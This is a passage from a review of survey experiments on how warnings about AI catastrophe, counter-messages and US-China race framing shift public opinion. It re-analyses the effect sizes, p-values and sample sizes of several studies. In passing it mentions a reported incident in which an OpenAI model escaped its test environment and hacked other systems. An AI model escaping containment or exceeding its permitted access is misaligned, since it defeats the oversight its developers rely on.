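They ran three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with short opening texts, all on one theme: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers.

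They were mainly interested in the complaint that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI already does. Marcus's reply to Coxon is close to this complaint. If the complaint were right, the extinction headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms.

The headlines raised belief in the danger they described. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI's capacity to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale, or about 7 points out of 100. The increase was 0.25 in the third experiment. On a ten-point version of the question in that experiment, the increase was only about 3 points out of 100 and was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

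Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second, people who had read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Straight after reading about extinction, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

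The first result is ambiguous because the main question asked participants how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later recognised that this could mix up different judgements. Someone whose rating rose may have decided that AI could wipe out humanity without thinking it any more likely to happen. In the later experiments, Hoes and Gilardi separated likelihood from capability, but the effects they report for the extinction headlines on existential risk are all for capability.

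The article plots the ratings of the group that read about AI's benefits but gives no estimate of how much those headlines changed them. The second experiment also asked about support for governing AI, but the article doesn't report how the headlines affected it. The experiments therefore show that extinction headlines change a belief, but not that they change what people want the government to do.

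Only a small pilot, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, links fear of AI to support for regulation. Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages count the people who moved in one direction, not the average effect, so they cannot go in the table above. They suggest that many readers go from fear to supporting regulation, but a forum post about a pilot is weak evidence.

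### What people rate as persuasive

Campaigners often use a cheaper method, asking people which messages they find convincing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues did this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes, and wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

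The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least. Unlike ordinary ratings, this method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message top marks.

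Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find AI takeover too remote from their own lives, though they say they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

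The ranking does not show how much any message changes opinion. If the six themes raised support for regulation by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 points, the last would get the lowest score even though it raised support. If none of the themes changed anyone's mind, one would still come first. A score of zero means only that people chose a message as the best about as often as the worst.

People also tend to choose messages they already agree with. Someone who already worries about her job will find a message about jobs compelling, but it may not change her opinion. She may find a message about extinction far-fetched and still come away slightly more worried. The two studies are therefore compatible. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential harm less likely than other harms, but the headlines still raised their estimate of AI's capacity to cause it.

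A high score also doesn't mean that people will act. In the focus groups that accompanied the test, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The lowest-scoring theme was only one kind of catastrophe warning. Another, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon may therefore work better than warning that AI itself will kill everyone.

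None of the 18 messages was a counter-message, so the test cannot show how a warning would fare against one. Polls that ask about both sides do not show which side people would choose if they had to weigh the two, since most people can find both convincing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that majorities of Americans considered the technology's benefits good reasons to develop it and its risks good reasons not to. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, only 18% disagreed with a passage predicting that AI would enormously improve quality of life.

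A warning's place in a longer story may matter too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages on AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all of these groups. It begins with current problems such as jobs, children and privacy, moves on to the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with catastrophe. Trippenbach's team tested short messages separately, so they could not have found that extinction works better at the end of such a story. But the dial tests had no control group either, and they recorded how people felt about a message, so they can't show what people believed a week later.

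### The arguments without a test

The counter-messages in these experiments were all about benefits. Researchers tested race language by itself in a 2018 survey experiment on an AI arms race. No published experiment appears to have given people the overhype argument alone and measured its effect on their fear of catastrophe or their support for regulation.

Testing the overhype argument alone might also make it look weaker than it is. People in Hoes and Gilardi's control groups already thought existential harm was relatively unlikely, so telling them that AI is less dangerous than they have heard would not have lowered their estimates much. The argument could have a much larger effect on people who have just read a warning, because it could undo any concern the warning raised.

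The control groups also date from 2024 and 2025. A control group today would include many people who have seen Coxon's post or news of the OpenAI incident. A new warning might move them less because they have already heard one, and the overhype argument might move them more.

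## Experiments that show people both messages about AI

Researchers have rarely shown people a catastrophe warning about AI and a reply to it in the same experiment. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), by James Bingaman, Paul Brewer, Ashley Paintsil and David Wilson, reports the experiment that came closest, run in March 2020. The experiment compared people who read a single message, two opposed messages or none. It appears to be the only published experiment on AI that has all four of the groups described earlier and a warning that mentions the end of humanity.

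### A hopeful sentence and a frightening one

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,936 American adults on its national panel. Everyone first read a one-sentence definition of AI, and respondents were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read a hopeful sentence saying that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", which Bingaman and colleagues call a "social progress" frame. Another read a frightening sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", which they call a "Pandora's box" frame. Both sentences began with the words "Some say that artificial intelligence". A third group read both sentences in random order, and the fourth read neither.

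Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 4, reversed the ban scores so that a higher number always meant more support for AI, and averaged the three. Apart from the percentages on development given earlier, they published only this average, so we can't tell whether reading both sentences affected support for a ban differently from support for funding.

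| What people read | People | Support for AI (0–4) | On a 0–100 scale | Difference from neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 | 62.5 | |
| Hopeful sentence only | 504 | 2.59 | 64.8 | +2.3 |
| Frightening sentence only | 490 | 2.41 | 60.3 | −2.3 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 | 63.8 | +1.3 |

Each sentence alone shifted support by about 2 points out of 100 in the expected direction, but neither shift was statistically significant. The only significant difference was between people who read only the hopeful sentence and people who read only the frightening one. Support was 1.3 points higher among people who read both than among people who read neither. The margin of error on that difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 2.9 points, so the net effect is indistinguishable from zero.

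The frightening sentence lowered support by 1 point among people who also read the hopeful one, and by 2.3 points among people who didn't. But the margin of error is again almost 3 points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the hopeful sentence cancelled the warning's effect or left it unchanged.

There is weak evidence that the hopeful sentence partly offset the effect of the frightening one. People who read both scored 3.5 points higher than people who read only the frightening one, a difference with a p-value of about 0.02 when tested alone. But the researchers compared all six pairs of groups, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This raises the p-value to about 0.1, which is not significant. The correction is rather strict here, because Bingaman and his co-authors had predicted this difference.

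They also tested whether the order of the two sentences mattered and found no significant difference. This is unsurprising because both sentences take ten seconds to read. The result is weak evidence about messages that reach people weeks apart.

The study's main problem is that the effects were tiny and the groups were too small to detect them reliably. With slightly under 500 people per group, it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a 2.3-point effect. An 80% chance would have required about 1,600 people per group. The researchers suggest that the effects were small because people read one brief sentence once. A one-sentence warning has very little effect for a counter-message to cancel.

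The article gives the overall average on the index as 2.65, even though none of the four groups averaged more than 2.59. Either there is a mistake or the researchers calculated the figures differently, perhaps with and without weighting the sample to match the population.

### Pictures of the Terminator

About three-quarters of the participants also saw pictures next to the text. Some saw Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, others saw two friendly-looking robots, and the largest group saw film villains, including a Terminator robot. The researchers assigned the pictures separately from the sentences, so some people who read neither sentence still saw a Terminator. The 62.5 in the table therefore isn't a pure measure of opinion without any message.

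The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the Siri and Amazon pictures, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the frightening sentence beside the film villains. This gap equals 12 points on a 100-point scale, nearly three times the average gap between the two sentences. Part of it is luck, since these are the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people, and chance alone would typically put about 7 points between the extremes. But real warnings usually come with a picture, a headline and a voice, so their effect may be closer to the 12-point gap than to the average one.

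Even with a bigger sample, the experiment would answer only part of the question. Extinction was the last item in a list of dangers, so a reader might have reacted to "disrupt lives" instead. The hopeful sentence is a brief version of the benefits argument and includes no case against regulation. Nobody asked participants how likely a catastrophe was or whether the government should regulate AI. A total ban is much more drastic than anything in the current American debate.

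### Tweets about AI art

Two years later, Brewer and a different team tested stronger messages. In December 2022, they surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images from a written description (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024, *Artists or art thieves?*). The messages were about art and didn't mention extinction, but some changed opinion measurably when shown alone, so there was an effect for an opposing message to cancel.

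The researchers randomly assigned people to see a screenshot of one real tweet, or none. There were four tweets:

- Suhail Doshi, founder of the company Playground AI, posted two generated images and wrote that he had no doubt "making AI art is real art".
- The artist R. J. Palmer wrote that a new generator could make art that "looks 100% human made", and that he was "extremely concerned".
- CNN reported that artists were furious to learn that their work had been used to train AI.
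- The *New York Times* reported that an AI-made picture had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The tweet gave both the accusation by artists that the winner had in effect cheated and his reply, "I won, and I didn't break any rules".

The *New York Times* tweet was the two-sided message. Participants then rated their support for AI art (whether they supported developing the generators, and whether the results can be real art and should be allowed to compete against human art). They also answered whether the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. The table shows each tweet's effect compared with seeing no tweet, converted to a 0-to-100 scale.

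| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief that generators take jobs and steal styles |
|---|---|---|
| AI art is real art (Doshi) | +5.8 | −3.5 (n.s.) |
| An artist's concern (Palmer) | −7.0 | +4.5 (n.s.) |
| Artists' anger (CNN) | −4.0 (n.s.) | +0.3 (n.s.) |
| Both sides of the prize dispute (*New York Times*) | −2.0 (n.s.) | +0.3 (n.s.) |

People who saw the *New York Times* tweet were about as supportive of AI art as people who saw nothing, but 7.8 points less supportive than people who saw Doshi's tweet, a significant difference. Brewer and his colleagues conclude that the result fits earlier findings that competing frames can cancel each other out.

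Bingaman's team reached the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. People who read both of their sentences ended up about where people who read neither did, but the team reported no evidence that competition neutralized a frame's effect. The two teams asked different questions. Bingaman's team compared the group that read both sentences with the groups that read one, and found no difference because one sentence had hardly any effect to begin with. In the art experiment, Doshi's and Palmer's tweets had each changed opinion, so a two-sided message with no effect looked like cancellation.

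This is a rather loose kind of cancellation, though, because the two-sided group never saw Doshi's tweet or Palmer's. They saw a single *New York Times* tweet about a dispute at a state fair. Adding Doshi's effect to Palmer's gives −1.3 points, close to the −2.0 for the *Times* tweet, but the match means nothing because the texts, pictures and sources were all different. A reader who thinks AI pictures are real art may still think it unfair to enter one in a contest for human artists, and one of the three questions about support was about that. Testing competition would have required showing one group both Doshi's tweet and Palmer's. The researchers acknowledge that using real tweets made it impossible to separate the effects of text, image and source, but say they used them because they are closer to what people encounter.

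With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the effect of the two-sided message is around 4.4 points. The message could plausibly have changed support by anything from a 6-point drop to a 2-point rise.

The researchers found no significant difference in how the tweets affected liberals and conservatives. Sniderman and Theriault would have expected the two-sided tweet to make people fall back on their prior values, but it isn't obvious which political values would apply to a computer-made painting. Palmer's worried tweet lowered support more among people who watch a lot of science fiction, which was the only background factor that mattered.

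The Charles Koch Foundation paid for the 2020 experiment and part of this one. Its founder is a businessman who has long campaigned against government regulation. The researchers take responsibility for both studies, and neither result favours one side of the regulation debate.

### Extinction arguments with the objections underneath

The polls in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) are much closer to the subject but much less rigorous. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had compiled ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know whether the public found the same ones weak as the people who compiled them. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds and calls the result "small and scrappy".

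Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Then they read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling they found it from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments listed underneath. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) gives examples. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with greater abilities would dominate humans. The replies are that elephants don't dominate beetles, despite being far more intelligent, and that powerful countries today don't usually wipe out weaker ones. Another argument is that AI will change the world too fast for people to steer, and the reply is that AI may not bring very rapid change.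 Most of these replies are forms of the overhype argument, without the accusation that anyone is exaggerating for money.

AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and ran the poll again.

| | Counterarguments included (first round) | No counterarguments (main round) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | about 500 |
| Lowered their estimate of doom | 21 (52.5%) | 15% |
| Kept the same estimate | 12 (30%) | 65% |
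| Raised their estimate | 7 (17.5%) | 20% |

In the main round, a warning on its own made people very slightly more worried, raising their average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. When objections followed the same kind of warning, people seem to have ended up less worried than before they read anything.

### How much weight the reversal can bear

A sign test shows whether the first round could be a fluke. It ignores the 12 people who didn't move and asks how often 28 tossed coins would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 7, in either direction:

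2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.013

Here C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 28. A split like that would happen by chance about once in 80 polls, so participants in the first round probably did tend to lower their estimates.

If exactly 500 people answered in the main round, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. The same test then gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the slight rise without counterarguments could easily be due to chance. Among people who changed their estimates, a quarter raised them in the first round, compared with 57% in the main round. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.002.

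The counterarguments are only one possible explanation for why the first round was different. AI Impacts could have randomly assigned people to see them or not at no extra cost, but it changed the text between polls instead. The two sets of answers therefore came from different people at different times, and the polls may have differed in other ways too.

One likely difference between the rounds is how people gave their answers. Depending on the version, participants typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used a slider changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Seventy percent of people in the first round changed their estimates, twice the share in the main round, perhaps because the counterarguments made them think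 harder or perhaps because more of them had a slider.

With forty people spread over ten arguments, each argument had about four readers, so the tendency for estimates to fall could come from two or three badly written arguments. The other two small rounds had only about 30 people in total. AI Impacts says estimates rose overall in the second round, which had no counterarguments, but gives no results for the third.

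Participants' ratings of the arguments AI Impacts showed them were only loosely related to whether they changed their minds, which is a problem for measuring frame strength by asking people what they find convincing. One of the eleven arguments was fake. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as a reason that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to the production of music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was third from the bottom at raising their estimates of doom. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, but the mismatch also occurred with a real argument, which one participant rated 4 out of 5 before cutting their estimate from 26% to zero. The average rating for every argument, real or fake, fell between 2 and 3.

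### Why the estimates may have fallen

AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the fall. If they did, there are several ways it could have happened.

The most obvious explanation is that nobody answered the objections. In O'Keefe's review, messages that raised objections without answering them were less persuasive than messages that raised none. In these polls, the warning included up to three objections, and people read them just before giving their second estimate. When a speaker can respond, as at the Harvard book talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the objections aren't the last thing people hear.

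However, O'Keefe compared one kind of message with another. An unanswered objection might cancel a warning's effect and still leave people as worried as they were at the start. In the climate experiment, the petition only brought people back to roughly their original estimates. For worry to fall below its starting level, something has to make the warning backfire.

The warnings may have backfired, as weak frames sometimes did when shown with strong ones in Chong and Druckman's experiments. The AI Impacts arguments are short chains of abstract steps with no examples. One is that AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The reply is that small changes can also have large effects, so by this logic "perhaps we should never leave the house". Someone with a vague sense that AI is dangerous might start by putting the chance of doom at 20%. If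 she then finds that the case for worrying is this weak, and reads a reply mocking it, she could quite reasonably lower her estimate to 10%.

Participants' first estimates were also very high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. One of the ten arguments was that the typical expert in several groups puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at about 0.4% to 5%. This was meant to alarm people, but it was reassuring to a participant who had just written 24%. In the main round, this argument did worst at raising estimates. A similar effect could explain part of the reversal if many people first gave a high number without really believing it, then thought about it properly after reading arguments on both sides.

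A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which would help distinguish between these explanations. If people lowered their estimates because nobody had answered the objections, the responses should restore most of their worry. If the warnings were too weak to begin with, the responses should make little difference. AI Impacts hasn't published such a test.

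The polls also have no group that read only the counterarguments. Without the warning, the counterarguments might have lowered people's estimates even further, in which case the warning partly offset them.

### No newer experiment with both messages

No published randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a group that read both a catastrophe warning about AI and a counter-message, such as the argument that AI is overhyped. The closest test is the first AI Impacts round, which had forty people.

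Newer experiments have shown people one side at a time. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, no group read both energy messages. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts read either safety arguments or a neutral article, apparently with no counter-message.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments, on 815 Americans recruited between January and May 2026. Describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", made little or no immediate difference to people's views. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all, the researchers gave 97 people a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. One excerpt said that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense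 power of nuclear weapons". The packet changed people's views substantially.

So as late as the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, a long warning could still change Americans' opinions despite the warnings they had already heard. The packets in this experiment were several pages long and participants had to pass a reading test, so they paid closer attention than most people would to a post on X. Hou's team also measured opinions right after people finished reading, with no reply from a critic.

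Two other studies showed people both sides without testing whether either one persuades. The Institute for Family Studies had the same voters rate quotations for and against AI, with the speakers' names removed and the order randomized. Every voter saw both sides, so the poll had no comparison group and measured agreement rather than changes in opinion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, and they also varied in who would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international. In every country, people preferred the proposals aimed at safety. This is useful evidence about what people want when they have to weigh safety against innovation, but the experiment didn't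 test whether arguments could change their preferences.

The newest research to use full scripts from both sides is the set of focus groups from July and August 2026 described in the previous section. Engagious tested a story in favour of safety rules and an opposing script, which it calls "techno-optimistic". Participants believed very little of the opposing script, which made the benefits argument at full strength. It promised rapid gains in health and lifespan, food production and the economy, and claimed that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use and tutor children with endless patience.

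That seems at odds with the 2020 experiment, in which the hopeful sentence shifted opinion as much as the frightening one did. The 2020 sentence may have worked better because it promised less. People more readily agree that AI "can" improve lives than that it will soon make them live far longer. Engagious also wrote both scripts and admits that the opposing one was full of weak arguments. Someone trying to defeat regulation would probably write less about extraordinary benefits and more about China or bureaucracy, which the conservative participants raised with little prompting.

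Engagious changed its safety script between the two rounds. The July script cited the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

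The comparison isn't randomized, since different groups met in different months and Engagious changed other parts of the script. But the result is consistent with the AI Impacts polls, where the appeal to expert opinion did worst. A warning that rests on who believes it is easy to attack, because a critic only needs to say that those people are selling something, whereas a critic of the Hugging Face example has to explain away an actual attack.

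## Experiments on the race with China

None of the experiments so far used the race argument. The best test of it is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included four versions of a short text about China. They ran it for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at the University of Oxford. They asked about military spending and cooperation with China rather than regulation, but no later experiment has tested the argument on the public more closely.

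### Three messages about an arms race

Everyone first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China, according to this introduction, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided people into four groups. One group read nothing more, and the others each read one message:

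- The stay-ahead message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI, especially for military use, to keep ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo from a National Security Council official who compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- The war warning said that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, leading to accidents such as an automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
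- The common humanity message began with the same paragraph about accidents, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and said that with proper management researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements in random order, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

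The table shows the percentages for the investment statement. It also shows the average answers to both statements, converted to a 0-to-100 scale where 50 is neutral.

| Message after the introduction | People | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Investment, average | Cooperation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 63.4 | 61.5 |
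| War warning | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 61.1 | 65.2 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 65.0 | 64.9 |

The war warning lowered support for military investment by 4.2 points but did not clearly raise support for cooperation, which rose only 1.3 points. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that none of the other messages changed people's preferences much.

The stay-ahead message did not increase support for the investment it called for. Support was 1.9 points lower than in the group that read only the introduction, and support for cooperation was 2.4 points lower. Both differences are within the margin of error, which is about 3.4 points if we ignore the survey weights. Given that margin, the message is unlikely to have raised support for investment by more than about 1.5 points.

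### What the reported "27%" measures

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war warning decreased agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%, so the 27% is neither a drop in percentage points nor the fraction of supporters who changed their minds.

The 27% appears to be the relative fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe coded the answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". They gave people who answered "don't know", about 13% of each group, the overall average, which was about 0.55. For the group that read no message, the average works out as

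(2 × 23.4 + 26.0 − 8.9 − 2 × 4.9) ÷ 100 + 0.133 × 0.55 ≈ 0.61.

The same calculation for the war warning gives 0.45. Before rounding, the fall is 0.168, which is 27% of the starting average.

That percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Zhang and Dafoe had coded the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The 4.2-point drop in the table doesn't depend on the starting point, so it can be compared with the effects in the other experiments. It is about as large as the rise in support for regulation, about 3 points, that risk messages produced in the articles and energy experiments.

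It is also less certain than the report suggests. The p-value is about 0.015, again ignoring the survey weights. The researchers tested three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction that Bingaman's team used would raise the p-value to about 0.09.

The common humanity message is another reason for caution, because it contained the same paragraph about accidents and nuclear escalation as the war warning, yet support for investment was almost the same as with no message. Musk's line about World War Three may have frightened people more than Hawking's line did, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have undone the alarm. If the ending did undo it, that would be a small example of a benefits argument offsetting a warning. But the gap between the two messages is 3.9 points with a margin of error of 3.4, so chance could account for much of it.

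### A warning on top of the race frame

Everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, including the control group, read an introduction saying that an arms race with China was beginning. Comparing the war warning with the introduction alone therefore comes closer to measuring the warning's effect on people who have also met the race frame. The warning still lowered support for military investment, so the race frame didn't cancel its effect completely.

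However, the introduction described a race without telling people that the US had to win it. No group read both the stay-ahead message and the war warning, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a full race argument and a warning together. Every group read the introduction, so we also can't tell how much the race frame had already raised support for military spending, or whether the warning would have had a larger effect without it.

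The two statements also included arguments from both sides. Anyone rating the investment statement read that America might fall behind and that the arms race might get worse. Participants given no message therefore still read the main point of each message in the question itself, which probably made all three messages look weaker.

The war warning also differs from a warning like Coxon's because the danger it described came from the race. Someone who accepted that China was a serious competitor could therefore still find it persuasive. Coxon's post did not address concerns about China.

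### Backing both policies

Most of Zhang and Dafoe's participants didn't see military investment and cooperation with China as opposing choices, although people who make the race argument usually present a choice between staying ahead and accepting limits. The correlation between participants' answers to the two statements was −0.05, so their views on military investment predicted almost nothing about their views on cooperation. About half of each group agreed with each statement.

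In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on these results, Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, because if the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 48%, the same as for everyone else.

They add that people who read the war warning were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive. The correlations in the Center for the Governance of AI's appendix are weak support for this. They were −0.12 among people who read the warning and −0.06 among those who read no message, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 500 people in each group.

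Supporting both policies can be consistent. During the Cold War, many Americans wanted both a stronger military and an agreement to limit the most dangerous weapons. So a message can persuade people that the race matters without making them any less willing to accept rules, and a study that measures only attitudes toward the race would miss this.

### How much people care about leading

More recent surveys ask only about the race. RAND, a nonprofit research institute that often advises the US government, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in the spring of 2025 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Asked on a scale from 0 to 10 how important it was for the US to be the world leader in AI, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or more. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% answered 10 and 72% answered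 6 or more.

RAND then examined whether these attitudes come from rivalry with China or from enthusiasm for a promising technology. It compared people who said they were more familiar with AI with people who said they were less familiar, controlling for sex, education and age. This was not an experiment, because nobody was randomly assigned to think about China or about technology. Those more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were about as worried about China as everyone else. RAND infers that support for American leadership is largely about seizing the technology's opportunities, while worry about China reflects attitudes to China in general.

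That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison can't establish it. Frequent ChatGPT users may differ from other people in income, politics, occupation or how closely they follow the news, and any of these could explain why they care more about American leadership. Researchers could easily run a randomized version by asking half the sample how worried they would be if China led the world in AI, and the other half the same question about Japan or Britain. The difference would show how much of the concern is about China.

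The level of support also depends on the wording. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to be the leader in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Pew's overall figure is well below RAND's 72%, probably because RAND's also counts people who answered just above the middle of the scale. Neither survey asked what people would give up to keep the lead, so the answers can't be read as opposition to regulation.

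### Experiments too small to find anything

Two much smaller randomized experiments tried to increase Americans' support for international cooperation on AI. The first, with 39 people, tested an exercise that asked participants whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. Most eventually concluded that they would trust nobody. The second, with 40 people, tested a scenario in which participants played a US president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

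These null results are very weak evidence of no effect. With about 20 people per group and the same spread of answers as before, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 22 points out of 100. The messages in the larger experiments rarely moved policy opinions by more than 5 points. Support also had little room to rise. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race was already between 5.6 and 6.1, or 77 to 85 out of 100. Even an exercise that fully persuaded every participant would have raised the average by only about 15 to 23 points, and that might have gone undetected.

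The high starting point is only weak evidence that Americans want cooperation. Participants agreed even more strongly that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI, but most people would probably say that about anything powerful. In the second experiment, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the attack on China, yet the two groups didn't differ detectably in their support for cooperation. As in the 2018 survey, general support for cooperation didn't predict what people would do about a particular threat.

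A third pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, measured the predictions of 42 participants instead. After reading about a national conflict driven by AI, they raised their estimate of the chance that the US and China would pause AI development together from 13% to 19%, and their estimate for a jointly monitored international project from 13% to 20%. These results don't show that support for cooperation grew, because someone can think a treaty is more likely without wanting one.

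### Randomized tests since 2025

Randomized tests of the argument that regulation helps China are hard to find for 2025 and 2026 in the US, China or Europe. The nearest is a pilot from *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, which Yujin Zhang, a political scientist at Columbia University, and Zu presented at a conference in 2025. They described either AI or electric vehicles to 199 Americans and randomly varied whether the technology belonged to the US, a friendly country or a competitor. Participants then said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use.

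Support for encouraging a domestic technology averaged 3.5, compared with 2.6 for an advanced technology owned by a competitor. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation, but the effect was smaller and no longer significant in a more detailed analysis. It is unclear whether people preferred a friend's technology to a competitor's, because the averages on the poster suggest they did, while the main regression suggests the opposite.

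If the result holds up in the larger samples that Zhang and Zu planned for the US and China, it would suggest that rivalry can make people want more government control of another country's technology. That could help a politician who wants to ban a Chinese chatbot. It would not show whether fear of losing to China would make people oppose safety rules for American companies.

In the seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in the UK, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international regulation to national regulation, but those in the US and China did not. This fits the idea that people in the two rival countries are reluctant to hand control to an international body. But support for regulating AI was highest in China, the US and the UK. People in the US and China evidently haven't concluded that the race requires them to do without rules,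 though nobody in the experiment read a message about the race.

### Emails to legislators

The race argument may matter more for politicians than for the public. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment from late 2021, in which two political scientists working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting it to a webinar on AI policy. Each email told a story, offered expert information, or described the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

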